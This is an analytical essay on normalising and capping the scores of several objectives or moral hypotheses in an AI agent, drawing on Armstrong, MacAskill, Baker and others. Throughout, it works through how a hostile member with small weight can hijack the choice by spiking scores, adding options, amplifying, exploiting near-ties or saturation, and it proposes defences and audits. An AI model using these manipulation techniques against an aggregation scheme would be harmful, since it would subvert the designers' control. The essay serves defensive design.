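Variance normalisation fixes the typical size of a member's scores but does not limit any particular score. Suppose there are 10,000 options, and a member scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation is about 0.01, so rescaling puts the favoured option about 100 points above all the others. An honest member that scores half the options −1 and half +1 has a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling leaves its scores unchanged.

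If the spiked member has a weight of 0.02 and the honest member 0.98, the spike adds 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 to the favoured option's lead, while the honest member can give a competing option a lead of at most 0.98 × 2 = 1.96. The agent therefore picks the favoured option even if the honest member scores it −1. With range normalisation, the two leads would be 0.02 and 0.98.

The spike's range grows with the square root of the number of options. With a million options the range is about 1,000, so a weight of 0.002 is enough for the spike to win. The largest possible range over N options is √(2N), which a member can reach by giving one option a very high score and another a very low score. An agent that searches through whole plans or pieces of text has far more than a million options, so variance normalisation alone gives it almost no protection.

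A designer can fix this by clipping the scores after normalising them. With limits of −3 and 3, the spike's lead in the first example falls from 2.00 to about 0.06. The damage bound then applies with R = 6, so the honest members' average can lose at most 6e/(1 − e) on the normalised scale.

### Mean-to-maximum normalisation and its axioms

Armstrong worked on this problem with the same three philosophers but prefers mean-to-maximum normalisation. He argues in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that an agent's job is to move the outcome from what a random policy would produce to the best it can achieve, so this distance is the natural unit. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, the mean-to-maximum distance is the most that someone would pay, in units of their own utility, to take over from a random chooser, while the full range is the most they would pay to take over from a nemesis.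 Armstrong doubts that the nemesis should matter and worries that counting the worst outcome invites extortion.

But a normalisation that doesn't use the worst outcome sets no lower limit on scores. Over 10,000 options, a member's scores can be −9,999 for one option and 1 for each of the rest. The mean is then 0 and the maximum is 1, so mean-to-maximum normalisation leaves the scores unchanged. Even with a weight of 0.001, the member's weighted score for that option is 10 points below its weighted score for any other.

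A comment below the willingness-to-pay essay suggests rationing vetoes. With ten hypotheses, each could rule out up to a tenth of the possible actions, but none could give any action an extremely high score. A hostile hypothesis then could not push the agent much below the top tenth of actions, as ranked by the honest hypotheses' average score. But it could veto that entire top tenth, and the actions within it may differ greatly in value according to the honest hypotheses.

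Armstrong compared the scales on several formal properties. He found that range normalisation, which he calls the "dumbest" of them, does best.

| Property | Range | Mean-to-maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a member's scores upside down does not change its scale | yes | no | yes |
| Duplicating an option changes nothing | yes | no | no |
| Information that no member cares about changes nothing | yes | yes | no |
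| Unchosen options never affect the choice | no | no | no |
| No member can ever gain by misreporting | no | no | no |

Failing the duplication test is dangerous if an adversary can propose options. Adding 95 copies of C to the five-option example increases Veto's range under mean-to-maximum from 5 to 100, while Steady's stays at 2. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord weight options by a prior probability instead of simply counting them, so copies can share the original's weight.

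Irrelevant information can change the result of variance normalisation. Suppose an agent chooses between X, worth 1, and Y, worth 0. Its two policies have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent sees a coin toss before it chooses, it has four policies, worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their standard deviation is about 0.35. Variance normalisation therefore increases the stakes in this decision by 41% relative to a member that values other things, even though no member cares how the coin lands. Armstrong considers this a serious flaw because real situations contain many such details.

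The random policy also depends on how we count options, and it includes actions that no hypothesis would recommend. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces it with a "random dictator", which picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight and follows that hypothesis's favourite policy. Duplicate options then no longer matter, but large weights are counted twice. Suppose two hypotheses with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 each score their own favourite 1 and the other's 0. The larger one scores the random dictator 0.9, which is 0.1 below its favourite, so the method divides its scores by 0.1. The smaller one's gap is 0.9, so its scores are divided by 0.9. After weighting, the larger hypothesis has 81 times the influence of the smaller one instead of 9 times.

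A comment on that essay points out that members could also sabotage each other by nominating a policy that is terrible for their rivals. Suppose the honest member has 0.9 of the weight and scores its best option 1, an ordinary one 0 and a catastrophe −100. A hostile member with the other 0.1 scores these options 0, 1 and 1.01, so it nominates the catastrophe. The honest member's scores must then be divided by 10.1, and its preference for the best option over the ordinary one is worth 0.089 after weighting. The hostile member's opposite preference is worth 0.110, so its nomination makes the agent choose the ordinary option, even though the catastrophe itself is not chosen.

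### The set of options behind the scale

The simplest reference set contains only the options now available. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this the narrow approach and show that it can lead an agent to make cyclical choices. Suppose three theories score options A, B and C as follows.

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

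When there are only two options, each theory gives 1 to the one it ranks higher and 0 to the other. B therefore beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Anyone who controls which pairs the agent sees, and in what order, can influence which option it ends up with.

The narrow approach also treats every decision as equally important to every member. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the reference set contains only x and y, range normalisation gives x four points and y one. If it also includes outcomes in which each of the other four dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny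 part of those children's ranges and y wins easily.

Arrow showed that no rule for combining preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Peitler and Schlag prove that relaxing either of two conditions on the list leads to range normalisation. The first relaxation allows the removal of options from the menu to change how the rule ranks the rest, and the range is then taken over the options on the menu. The second allows preferences about unavailable options to count, and the range is then taken over everything possible in the setting. Peitler and Schlag also criticise a related approach that leaves the relevant set open, because a planner could justify almost any decision by handpicking the set.

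A small case in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows how a third option could change which of two others wins. One member scores three options 1, 0 and 0, and an equally weighted member scores them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first member's scores become 1, 1/2 and 0, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither member has changed its ranking of those two. Making the third option worse for the first member would change its scores in this way, because the range being rescaled would stretch to include that option.

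An adversary can do the same to Steady by adding an option F that Steady scores −90 and the other two members score 0. The agent will not choose F, but Steady's range grows from 8 to 100, and the normalised difference between its scores for A and E shrinks from 1 to 0.08. Range normalisation now gives E a total of 0.936, B 0.884 and A 0.8, so the agent chooses E, as Spike favours. Variance normalisation also switches to E. The hard clip still chooses A because its limits do not depend on the options. A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* describes the same trick with impossible outcomes, which can weaken a theory under which they would be extremely good or bad.

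Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options affect it. An option is dominated if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid this by measuring each member's range only over undominated options. That would exclude F, since B is equally good for Spike and Veto and far better for Steady. But if Spike scores F at 501, F becomes Spike's favourite and is no longer dominated, so F counts towards the ranges again and the agent chooses E. This method therefore works when preferences are honest, but not against a member that can both add an option and score it highly.

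The broad approach of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord is a compromise between scaling over the options currently available and scaling over every conceivable option. It averages the range or variance over the situations an agent might face, weighted by a prior probability, so a decision about lying can have low stakes under utilitarianism and high stakes under Kantian ethics. They admit that it would be hard to use, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible ones, but they are defining the right answer, not a practical procedure. A designer would estimate the scale from a sample of typical options. An extreme score on one option in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, so the designer still needs to clip scores outside the sample's range.

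Sampling raises another problem if members score different options. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies voters who each rate a few items from a very large collection. Suppose one voter rates only two excellent films and another rates only two terrible ones. Range normalisation gives the worse of the excellent films 0 and the better of the terrible films 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable rules which normalise each voter separately can fail to recover preferences that all voters share. Using a few shared items as anchors helps make voters' scores comparable, but they warn that results often change sharply when the set of anchors changes, so one voter can have too much influence.

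One could also set the common scale with a shared resource instead of a set of options. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes making one dollar worth the same to every theory, so that remote possibilities don't determine everyday behaviour. The commenter acknowledges that a theory that hardly values money would then get enormous scores for everything else. A hostile member could exploit this by pretending to be indifferent to money.

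### When to set the scale

A scale based on expected scores can give a theory far too much or too little weight once the agent learns more. A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives the example of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and an agent that does not know how big the universe is. Suppose the theory has a million points at stake in a large universe and 10 in a small one, with a 1% chance that the universe is large. The expected stake is about 10,000, so the agent divides the theory's scores by 10,000. If the universe turns out to be large, the theory's range becomes 100, and the agent would put almost all of its effort into total utilitarianism. If it turns out to be small, the range becomes 0.001, and the agent would put almost no effort into it.

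A hostile member can exploit this by making its scores vary only if an unlikely event happens. If the event has a 1% chance, the member's scores can span a range of 100 when it happens and still have an expected range of 1. With a weight of 0.02, the member then contributes 2 points, while honest members whose scores stay between 0 and 1 together contribute at most 0.98. The damage bound still holds on average before anyone knows whether the event will happen, but it offers no protection once the event has happened. Capping the score of every outcome, not only the expected score of each policy, solves the problem because no discovery can then move a member's score beyond the limits.

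Armstrong suggests normalising separately for each possible size of universe. He notes that this gives total utilitarianism less weight in larger universes, which is odd for a theory that cares about numbers. Recalculating the scale after every discovery is also a problem, because once events have settled a member's main concern, range normalisation stretches the trivial differences that remain to fill the full range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour a fixed prior because, if the scale kept changing, someone might have to choose A while knowing they would afterwards wish they had chosen B.

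### Hard limits and diminishing returns

The shape of the cap affects whether the agent compromises between hypotheses. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can move between a left, a middle and a right square. One hypothesis, weighted 0.501, gives a point for every turn on the left, and the other, weighted 0.499, gives a point for every turn on the right. The robot goes left and stays there. A hard cap of one point per turn makes no difference because neither hypothesis gives more than that.

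Armstrong then makes each further turn on a square worth slightly less. After n turns there, the next is worth 1/(log n + 1), which is still about 0.13 after a thousand turns. The robot now keeps returning to both squares as long as neither weight is zero, however unequal the weights are. But the total value isn't capped. Without discounting it grows forever, so a rule can encourage compromise without limiting an adversary.

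Suppose an agent has a fixed budget of 100 units to divide between two hypotheses with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each hypothesis's score depends only on the spending on its own goal.

| Score for spending s | Spending | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| s/100 | 100 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| s/80, with a ceiling of 1 | 80 and 20 | 1 and 0.25 |
| s/50, with a ceiling of 1 | 50 and 50 | 1 and 1 |
| √(s/100) | 69 and 31 | 0.83 and 0.55 |

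Under a hard ceiling, the second hypothesis gets only what is left after the first reaches its limit. The square-root curve gives the agent a reason to compromise from the first unit, because early spending on a neglected goal is worth more than further spending on a favoured one. The S-shaped curve in the first table of this section does this only above its midpoint. Below the midpoint, each additional unit is worth more than the last, which favours spending everything on one hypothesis. If scores cannot be negative, 1 − e^(−r/k) is a better choice because it flattens from the start.

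Compromise isn't always an improvement. In the original robot example, Armstrong argues that a supporter of either hypothesis, before knowing which was likelier, would have accepted a policy of backing the likelier one, because alternating wastes turns in the middle. He expects this policy to cause trouble when the correct hypothesis tends to get a lower weight than its rivals, or when real values have diminishing returns that the hypotheses leave out. As with the paperclips and staples, even a linear mixture favors a compromise if a middle option is good enough, such as an extra square Armstrong adds that is worth 0.7 to the left hypothesis and 0.5 to the right one.

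The curve's shape gives little protection against an adversary that knows it, because the adversary can work backwards from the capped scores it wants and report the raw scores that produce them. Armstrong replied, "It doesn't, not really," when a reader asked how the model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, which also relied on diminishing returns, would deal with adversarial agents.

### Matching the scale to the threat

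If members may be hostile but the designer controls the options, range normalisation is the safest starting point. The designer should calculate each member's range on a reference set that no member can influence, fix that range before deployment, and clip any later scores that fall outside it. Every normalised score then stays between 0 and 1, so the damage bound applies. If an adversary can add options, the scale must not depend on the options it adds. Fixed limits are best if the raw units are meaningful; otherwise, a frozen reference set is adequate.

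Variance normalisation is the better choice when the members are honest but use different units, particularly if some of them score nearly every option at one of two extremes. Clipping the results at a few standard deviations does little harm and also protects against an unnoticed spike. Mean-to-maximum normalisation also suits honest members, but it needs a floor if any member might want to block an option. A smooth curve is useful when the designer wants the agent to hedge between plausible hypotheses, provided that the honest scores spread over most of the curve's range. In the five-option example the honest scores covered less than a fifth of the range, and a member with a tenth of the weight could veto the best option.

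## What capping costs when the objectives are honest

The damage bound applies to honest members too. An honest member with a weight of 0.01 can overrule the others only if their average favours the other option by less than 0.0101. Suppose the correct hypothesis has that weight and counts the suffering of farmed fish. If the other hypotheses favour building a new fish farm by 0.02 on average, the capped mixture still ranks building it higher, whether the farm would hold a thousand fish or a billion.

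### Theories with no upper limit

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that we can't avoid this cost by declaring that value is bounded, because some moral theories are unbounded by their own standards. Total utilitarianism, for example, gives each additional happy life the same value as the last. Baker is criticizing MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend a weighted sum of moral theories and hope it can use a solution to fanaticism from ordinary decision theory, such as bounded utility.

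One could define a version of total utilitarianism in which value levels off as welfare grows. Baker points out that this creates a rival theory and leaves the original in place. Someone who moves 99% of their credence in total utilitarianism to the new version still has the other 1% in a theory with unlimited scores, which is enough to make the weighted sum fanatical.

A defender could reply that a moral theory only specifies which utility function it is fitting to have, and that every rational person's utility function is bounded. Baker answers that it seems rational to value each happy day equally and to gamble on happy days at fair odds, which requires an unbounded function. Even someone who disagrees can't be certain, and any remaining doubt brings the unbounded theories back into consideration.

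Excluding theories that we know to be false doesn't work either, because of amplified theories. An amplified version of a theory recommends the same acts for the same reasons but multiplies all the stakes by some number k. MacAskill and colleagues accept that such versions exist, since they think many moral theories share a common scale. We normally judge a theory by its verdicts, its explanations, its simplicity and its fit with our other beliefs. Baker argues that an amplified version does about as well as the original on all of these, so we have only raw intuition to tell them apart.

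Baker also argues that knowledge requires reliable judgment. Suppose amplification becomes fanatical at k = 1,000. Someone who rejects that version for being fanatical could easily have rejected the version with k = 999.9999999 on the same grounds, and would have been mistaken, so their judgment isn't reliable enough. But this argument only applies to versions near the boundary, and gives us no reason to take k = 10¹⁰⁰ seriously.

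Credences have to add up to one, so they must eventually shrink as k grows, and the average amplification depends on how fast they do. With a credence of 1/2 in k = 2, 1/4 in k = 4, 1/8 in k = 8 and so on, the average is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. With credences of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on for the same values of k, it is 3. We can't work out which series to use from the theories' verdicts.

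Amplification is also an easy attack. A hostile supplier can amplify a respectable hypothesis, and a test that compares the hypothesis's rankings with human judgments won't detect the change.

### Equal influence for unequal stakes

Range normalisation gives a theory and all its amplified versions identical scores, which solves this problem completely. Baker objects that it also erases real differences in stakes. For example, someone might have equal credence in the ethics of Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* and in Dudeism. Singer's ethics is very demanding and requires people to do far more to relieve distant suffering. Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*, mainly teaches people to take it easy.

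Baker thinks this person should put much more time and money into helping others than into bowling, because far more is at stake if Singer is right. After normalisation the two outlooks have equal influence, so if the person must choose one and their credence in Dudeism rises to 51%, they go bowling.

Normalising over many kinds of decision helps a little, but the scores still can't reflect that more is at stake overall under Singer's outlook than under Dudeism. Baker doubts that any method based on maximising an expected score can be sensitive to stakes without being fanatical.

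### A cap in the decision rule

Another proposal keeps each theory's stakes at full size but has the agent's decision rule compress them, because the agent is averse to risk. A designer can defend a capped mixture in the same way, treating the cap as a limit on how far one hypothesis can move the choice rather than as a claim about what has value. Baker finds the proposal plausible and illustrates it with a rule that converts a score x to 100 × tanh(x/100), an S-shaped function that barely changes scores near zero and keeps every result between −100 and 100.

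Baker applies the rule to two cases. In the first, a moderate theory with a weight of 0.99999 scores two options 10 and 5, while a fanatical theory with the remaining 0.00001 scores them 5 and 1,000,000. In the second, a theory with a weight of 0.49 scores the options 100,000 and 0, and a theory with a weight of 0.51 scores them 0 and 10,000. In the last column below, 100,000 replaces both 100s in the formula.

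| Case | No cap | Cap of 100 | Cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical theory | 10 and 15 | 9.97 and 5 | 10 and 6 |
| Two high-stakes theories | 49,000 and 5,100 | 49 and 51 | 37,318 and 5,083 |

A cap of 100 stops the fanatical theory but gives the wrong answer in the second case. Both theories reach the cap there, so the agent follows the one with slightly more weight, even though the other has ten times as much at stake. Baker says a different curve could reverse this verdict without solving the general problem, and the last column supports that. The looser cap handles both cases, but it would fail in the second if the stakes were 10 million and 1 million. It would also let a fanatical theory with a weight of 0.0001 add 10 points to the option it ranks highest, enough to override the moderate theory's 5-point preference.

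To stop a member with a small weight w from overturning a d-point preference, the cap must be below about d/w. In the first case, that limit is 5/0.00001, or 500,000. A tighter cap hides real stakes without giving more protection against that member.

This defence assumes that the scores share a scale, which Baker grants for the sake of argument. It also assumes that an agent pursuing moral value should be risk-averse enough to keep its utility bounded.

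### Gambles that a capped agent refuses

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this much caution has a drawback. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket that is certain to give them one more year of happy life. The devil offers them a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹.

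Each swap looks worthwhile, but making all of them looks disastrous. A timid agent refuses at least one swap, because no increase in the prize there can make up for a tiny loss of probability. A reckless agent is fanatical, meaning it accepts any odds if the prize is large enough. An agent that is neither must violate transitivity, the rule that an option better than B must also be better than everything B is better than.

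To see why, suppose an agent isn't timid. A large enough prize then always justifies a slight drop in probability, and repeated drops can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. By transitivity, the agent prefers the final gamble to the original certainty, so it is reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when its utility has an upper limit, so a capped agent is always timid.

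For example, let the utility of n good lives be 1 − 1/n², with 0 for no lives. Ten lives for certain have a utility of 0.99. A 0.9 chance of N lives has an expected utility of 0.9 × (1 − 1/N²), which is below 0.9 however large N is. The agent therefore prefers ten lives to a 90% chance of eight billion, and would still prefer them to a 99% chance. If we apply the same function to years of life, the agent stops trading with the devil at a hundred years, because that ticket has an expected utility of 0.9979 and the next one, for a thousand years, has 0.9970.

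A floor causes the opposite problem. If n deaths have a utility of −(1 − 1/n²), ten certain deaths score −0.99, while a 90% chance of killing everyone scores about −0.9, so the agent would take the gamble for the 10% chance of killing nobody. Beckstead and Thomas find such risk-seeking especially implausible, and in a machine it would be more dangerous than excessive caution.

A cap on total welfare can even favour an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both get 10 units of welfare or both get nothing. Under the alternative, heads gives 9 units to one person and tails gives 9 to the other. Each person would rather have an even chance of 10 than of 9. But the alternative guarantees a total of 9, which has a utility of 0.988 on the same curve, while the first option has an expected utility of only 0.499. Petra Kosonen raises the general problem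 in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University.

Raising the cap reduces these problems but brings back some of the behaviour the cap was meant to prevent. Suppose utility rises in proportion to the number of lives up to 10¹⁵, then stays flat. The agent sensibly prefers a 90% chance of saving a thousand people to saving ten for certain. But it also lets one person die for a one in 10¹⁴ chance of saving 10¹⁵ people, because that chance is worth ten lives in expectation. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high cap can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical.

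### How near the cap the world already is

The calculations above started from zero good lives. If the function covers every good life that ever exists, the agent also needs to know how many there have been. Suppose five good lives already exist elsewhere. On the curve 1 − 1/n², adding ten more for certain raises utility from 0.96 to 0.9956, a gain of 0.0356. A 90% chance of adding eight billion gains 0.036, so the agent now takes the gamble it refused before.

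Philosophers discuss this as an Egyptology problem, because the best choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. One reply in the online discussion *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* points out that a bounded function need not have a small bound. If the total welfare of ancient Egyptian civilisation counts as one point, the bound could still be above 10¹⁰⁰. Another participant hopes for a curve on which past welfare reduces the value of all future gains by the same proportion, which would leave our choices unchanged.

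The curve 1 − e^(−n/k) has this property. If b lives already exist, the value of every further gain is multiplied by e^(−b/k), so a single agent ranks its gambles the same way as long as b is independent of their outcomes. In a mixture, though, the other members' scores don't shrink. If b is five times k, an honest member on this curve has a remaining range of 0.0067. An adversarial member with 1% of the weight and a full range of 1 would have more influence than the honest member with the other 99%.

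Past welfare can matter in stranger ways when it is related to the outcome of a choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that the past was horrible. Suppose the total is 30k if the official history is true and 5k if it is false, with a one in a million chance that it is false. On the exponential curve, a small benefit is worth about 72 billion times as much if the history is false. Even at those odds, the agent would choose an action that helps one person only if the history is false over one that helps 70,000 people only if it is true.

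Kosonen argues that no choice of curve can completely avoid this dependence. Suppose a safe option is certain to create one happy life and a risky one has a 2% chance of creating 99. An agent with a low cap may prefer the safe option. Now suppose a distant planet has a 2% chance of containing no happy lives and a 1% chance of containing each number from 1 to 98, and the risky option succeeds exactly when the planet has none.

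If we count the lives in both places, the safe option gives a 2% chance of 1 life and a 1% chance of each number from 2 to 99. The risky option gives a 2% chance of 99 lives and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. These distributions are identical except that one percentage point of probability falls on 1 life under the safe option and on 99 under the risky one. An agent that prefers more lives in total should therefore choose the risky option, even if it would have chosen the safe one without the planet.

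A designer can avoid the problem by scoring only the difference that the agent's options make, which keeps each member's range the same however good the past was. The agent would then still choose the safe option in Kosonen's case and accept a worse distribution of total lives. That seems acceptable in a mixture with untrusted members, because otherwise a good past could leave an honest member with no influence on the choice.

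### Uncertainty about whether to cap

Baker's other objection to capping in the decision rule is that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to cap. In the case with the fanatical theory, the uncapped rule favours the second option by 15 to 10 and the capped rule favours the first by 9.97 to 5. If someone averages the two rules and gives the uncapped one a weight of 0.01, the average favours the first option. But if the fanatical theory's score rises from 1 million to 50 million, the average favours the second. If the score is infinite, the average favours the second option however small the weight on the uncapped rule, as long as it isn't zero.

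Baker concludes that a supporter of capping has to justify ignoring a decision rule under which far more is at stake, but doesn't claim that the fanatical option is right, because there is no agreed method for combining decision rules.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a stronger result from assumptions about preferences. Suppose the agent and every theory in the mixture rank gambles by expected utility, and the agent never goes against a preference that some theory has and no other theory opposes. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. If any of those functions is unbounded, the sum is too, so an agent with any credence in a reckless theory must itself be reckless.

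A capped mixture that still maximises expected utility has to break the assumption that unopposed preferences prevail. Suppose one member ranks gambles by the expected number of lives saved, so it prefers a 90% chance of saving a thousand people to saving ten for certain, and every other member is indifferent. If the designer caps that member's scores with the curve 1 − 1/n², where n is the number of people saved, the mixture saves the ten, even though the only member with a preference prefers the gamble.

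We can reach the same conclusion informally by comparing prizes across the two views of value. An even chance of 10 billion points, which we get only if value is unbounded, seems better than an even chance of 50,000 points, which we get only if it is bounded. If value is unbounded, a tiny chance of an infinite prize is better still. By transitivity, that tiny chance is better than the even chance of 50,000 points, so the unbounded view determines our choices. But this assumes that a point means the same on both views, which a supporter of normalisation would deny.

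Baker suggests hard externalism about decision theory as a possible way out. On this view, an agent should follow whichever decision theory is correct, and there is no further theory about what to do when unsure which one that is. If the correct theory is bounded, doubts about it don't affect what the agent should do.

Whether or not the philosophy is right, a designer can build a machine that follows one capped rule and gives no weight to the uncapped alternative, even if the designer has doubts. If the designer wants to include the uncapped rule as a member, they can limit its scores in the same way as the other members', so that the damage bound covers it too. Baker could fairly object that this assumes the answer, but it does prevent the machine from reasoning its way to dropping the cap.

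Philosophers still disagree about whether to reject fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that rejecting it has worse implications than accepting it. Barrett finds in *In Defence of Moderation* that the case against fanaticism grows stronger on reflection. Tarsney favors an intermediate position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, on which an agent may have no settled preference between a safe option and a fanatical gamble.

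Uncapped agents are also easy to exploit, as Kosonen shows. Suppose such an agent owns a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. Once it sees its winnings, which are always finite, it will pay $100 to swap them for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. Since it can predict this, it will pay $50 in advance to prevent the swap. It has then paid $50 to keep what it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

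### Missed warnings and false alarms

A designer therefore has to compare two mistakes, ignoring a true warning and obeying a false one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets a true warning on one of them. Ignoring that warning would lose 1,000 points, while obeying a false warning loses 5. Every warning comes from a member with a weight of 0.01. Without a cap, the agent obeys them all. With a cap that limits every member to a range of 5 points, the agent ignores the true warning, but it loses at most 5/99, or about 0.05 points, on each false one.

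| False warnings | Total loss without a cap | Largest total loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,001 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,051 |
| 9,999 | 49,995 | 1,505 |

The cap becomes the better choice when there are about 202 false warnings for each genuine one. If all the members come from a trusted source and someone has checked their units, false warnings may be much rarer than that, and a loose cap is better. If outsiders can supply members, the bottom row is more realistic. An adversary loses nothing by exaggerating, so once it knows there is no cap, it has reason to exaggerate in every decision.

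An adversary can also override the genuine warning by reporting a larger number. The uncapped agent then loses the 1,000 points too, so the cap no longer has any disadvantage in this example. Even a supporter of a high-stakes theory should want a cap in that situation, because without one the member reporting the largest number decides, and that may not be the member with the most at stake.

The comparison depends heavily on the size of the genuine warning. If ignoring it would lose a million points, the break-even point rises to about 200,000 false warnings for each genuine one. A fanatic can always imagine a warning large enough to justify removing the cap, so the designer has to decide in advance how large a claim the agent should act on without further evidence.

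A person can review claims that exceed the cap. The designer can store the uncapped scores and have the agent pause for review whenever a member reaches its limit in opposing the option that is about to win. Capping the 1,000-point warning would then only cause a delay, provided that the reviewer recognises the warning as genuine. But an adversarial member could trigger a review of every decision, so the designer needs to limit how many reviews each member can trigger, and should stop a member from triggering more after repeated false alarms.

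## How a small minority can still decide the outcome

Suppose every member of a mixture has its scores capped between 0 and 1, and adversarial members hold 3% of the weight. The damage bound then limits the loss in the honest members' average score to 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. But the adversarial members can still decide between any two options whose honest averages differ by less than that. Little is lost if the honest members are nearly indifferent between the options. The loss can be large if the options differ enormously but their capped scores are nearly equal, or if the adversarial members' real share of a decision is well above 3%.

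### Near-ties and even splits

A theory with very little weight can decide the outcome by breaking a tie, which Szabo and colleagues don't count as fanaticism. Their example is a variant of the firefighter robot's problem. Utilitarianism scores the left room -1 and the right room -2, while a milder deontology scores them -2 and -1. If these were the only two theories and had equal weights, the robot would have to choose at random. But a third theory, with a weight of 0.01, scores the left room -1 and the right room 0. With the other two weighted 0.495 each, the left room totals -1.495 and the right room -1.485, so the robot goes right.

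If the third theory has 3% of the weight, the right room's lead grows to 0.03. Both rooms still average -1.5 under the other two theories, so choosing the right room doesn't lower that average, even if the third theory is hostile.

The average doesn't show which theory loses, though. If utilitarianism is correct, going right loses one life in expectation. If a coin decided a hundred such ties, it would favour each theory about 50 times, but an adversary could favour deontology every time. A median doesn't help when voters are evenly split. Allouah and colleagues prove that one extra voter can then move the median across the whole gap between the two camps, however many voters there are.

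Near-ties are common in practice. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The second-placed model had taken part in more comparisons than any other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

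Trying every small group of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They start with the models whose scores are closest, since those rankings are usually the easiest to change. They then remove the most influential votes and recalculate the ranking exactly. Any change they find this way is real, but the method can miss some fragile rankings.

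For a weighted sum, the same test needs no estimates. An auditor removes members one at a time, starting with the one that most prefers the winner to a given rival, until the rival's total equals the winner's. With equal weights, this finds the smallest group that decided between the two. The auditor only has to check rivals whose totals are within 0.03 of the winner's, because the honest members' favorite option can't be further behind than that. If removing 3% of the weight or less changes the choice, the auditor then checks how much the remaining members prefer the rival.

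One fix is to toss a coin whenever two totals are within 0.03 of each other. An adversary with 3% of the weight can then force a coin toss, but it can't make the worse option win outright. It can force the toss only if the honest averages differ by at most 0.06/0.97, or about 0.062. The expected loss is at most half of that, which is no higher than the original bound. With many options, however, the expected loss from a random choice could be almost 0.062 if most of the contenders are that much worse than the best.

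### A compressed scale

Suppose the honest members set their scales using imagined extremes, with 0 for saving nobody and 1 for saving ten billion people. They give today's options, A and B, average scores of 0.501 and 0.499. The adversary scores A at 0 and B at 1. The weighted totals are 0.486 for A and 0.514 for B, so the agent picks B.

The loss of 0.002 is far below the damage bound, but it represents 20 million lives and everything at stake in the decision. An adversary with just over 0.2% of the weight could have caused it.

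A small minority can decide the outcome even if nobody has tampered with the honest members' scales. If 99.8% of an honest hypothesis's range depends on something that none of today's options can affect, its scores for those options can differ by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary can use its whole range on every decision.

To detect the problem, an auditor can multiply each member's weight by the fraction of its range that it uses on today's options. The honest members' combined figure is 0.97 × 0.002, or 0.00194, and the adversary's is 0.03, so by this measure the adversary has 94% of the influence. An honest member might also use its full range if today's decision is critical, so a high figure justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

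A designer can repair this by giving ordinary outcomes more of the scale. Suppose almost all real options fall within a band 0.01 wide on the original scale. The designer could stretch that band to cover the middle 0.8 of a new scale and squeeze everything else into the remaining 0.2. The difference between A and B becomes 0.16, and an adversary would need almost 14% of the weight to reverse their ranking. Differences between extreme outcomes shrink to about a fifth of their original size, so a catastrophe still counts heavily, but the agent's attitude to gambles changes.

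### Saturation

A member is saturated when its scores have reached a limit and no longer distinguish between options. Suppose the honest members score options by lives saved, and their scores reach the upper limit at 100 lives.

| Option | Lives saved | Honest score | Adversary's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

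The agent picks A. The honest hypotheses' average capped score is the same for both options, so the adversary only has to break a tie, but 99,900 lives are lost as a result. Any weight above zero would have let the adversary do this. The same thing can happen at the floor, where an adversary can choose between a bad outcome and a far worse one if both score 0.

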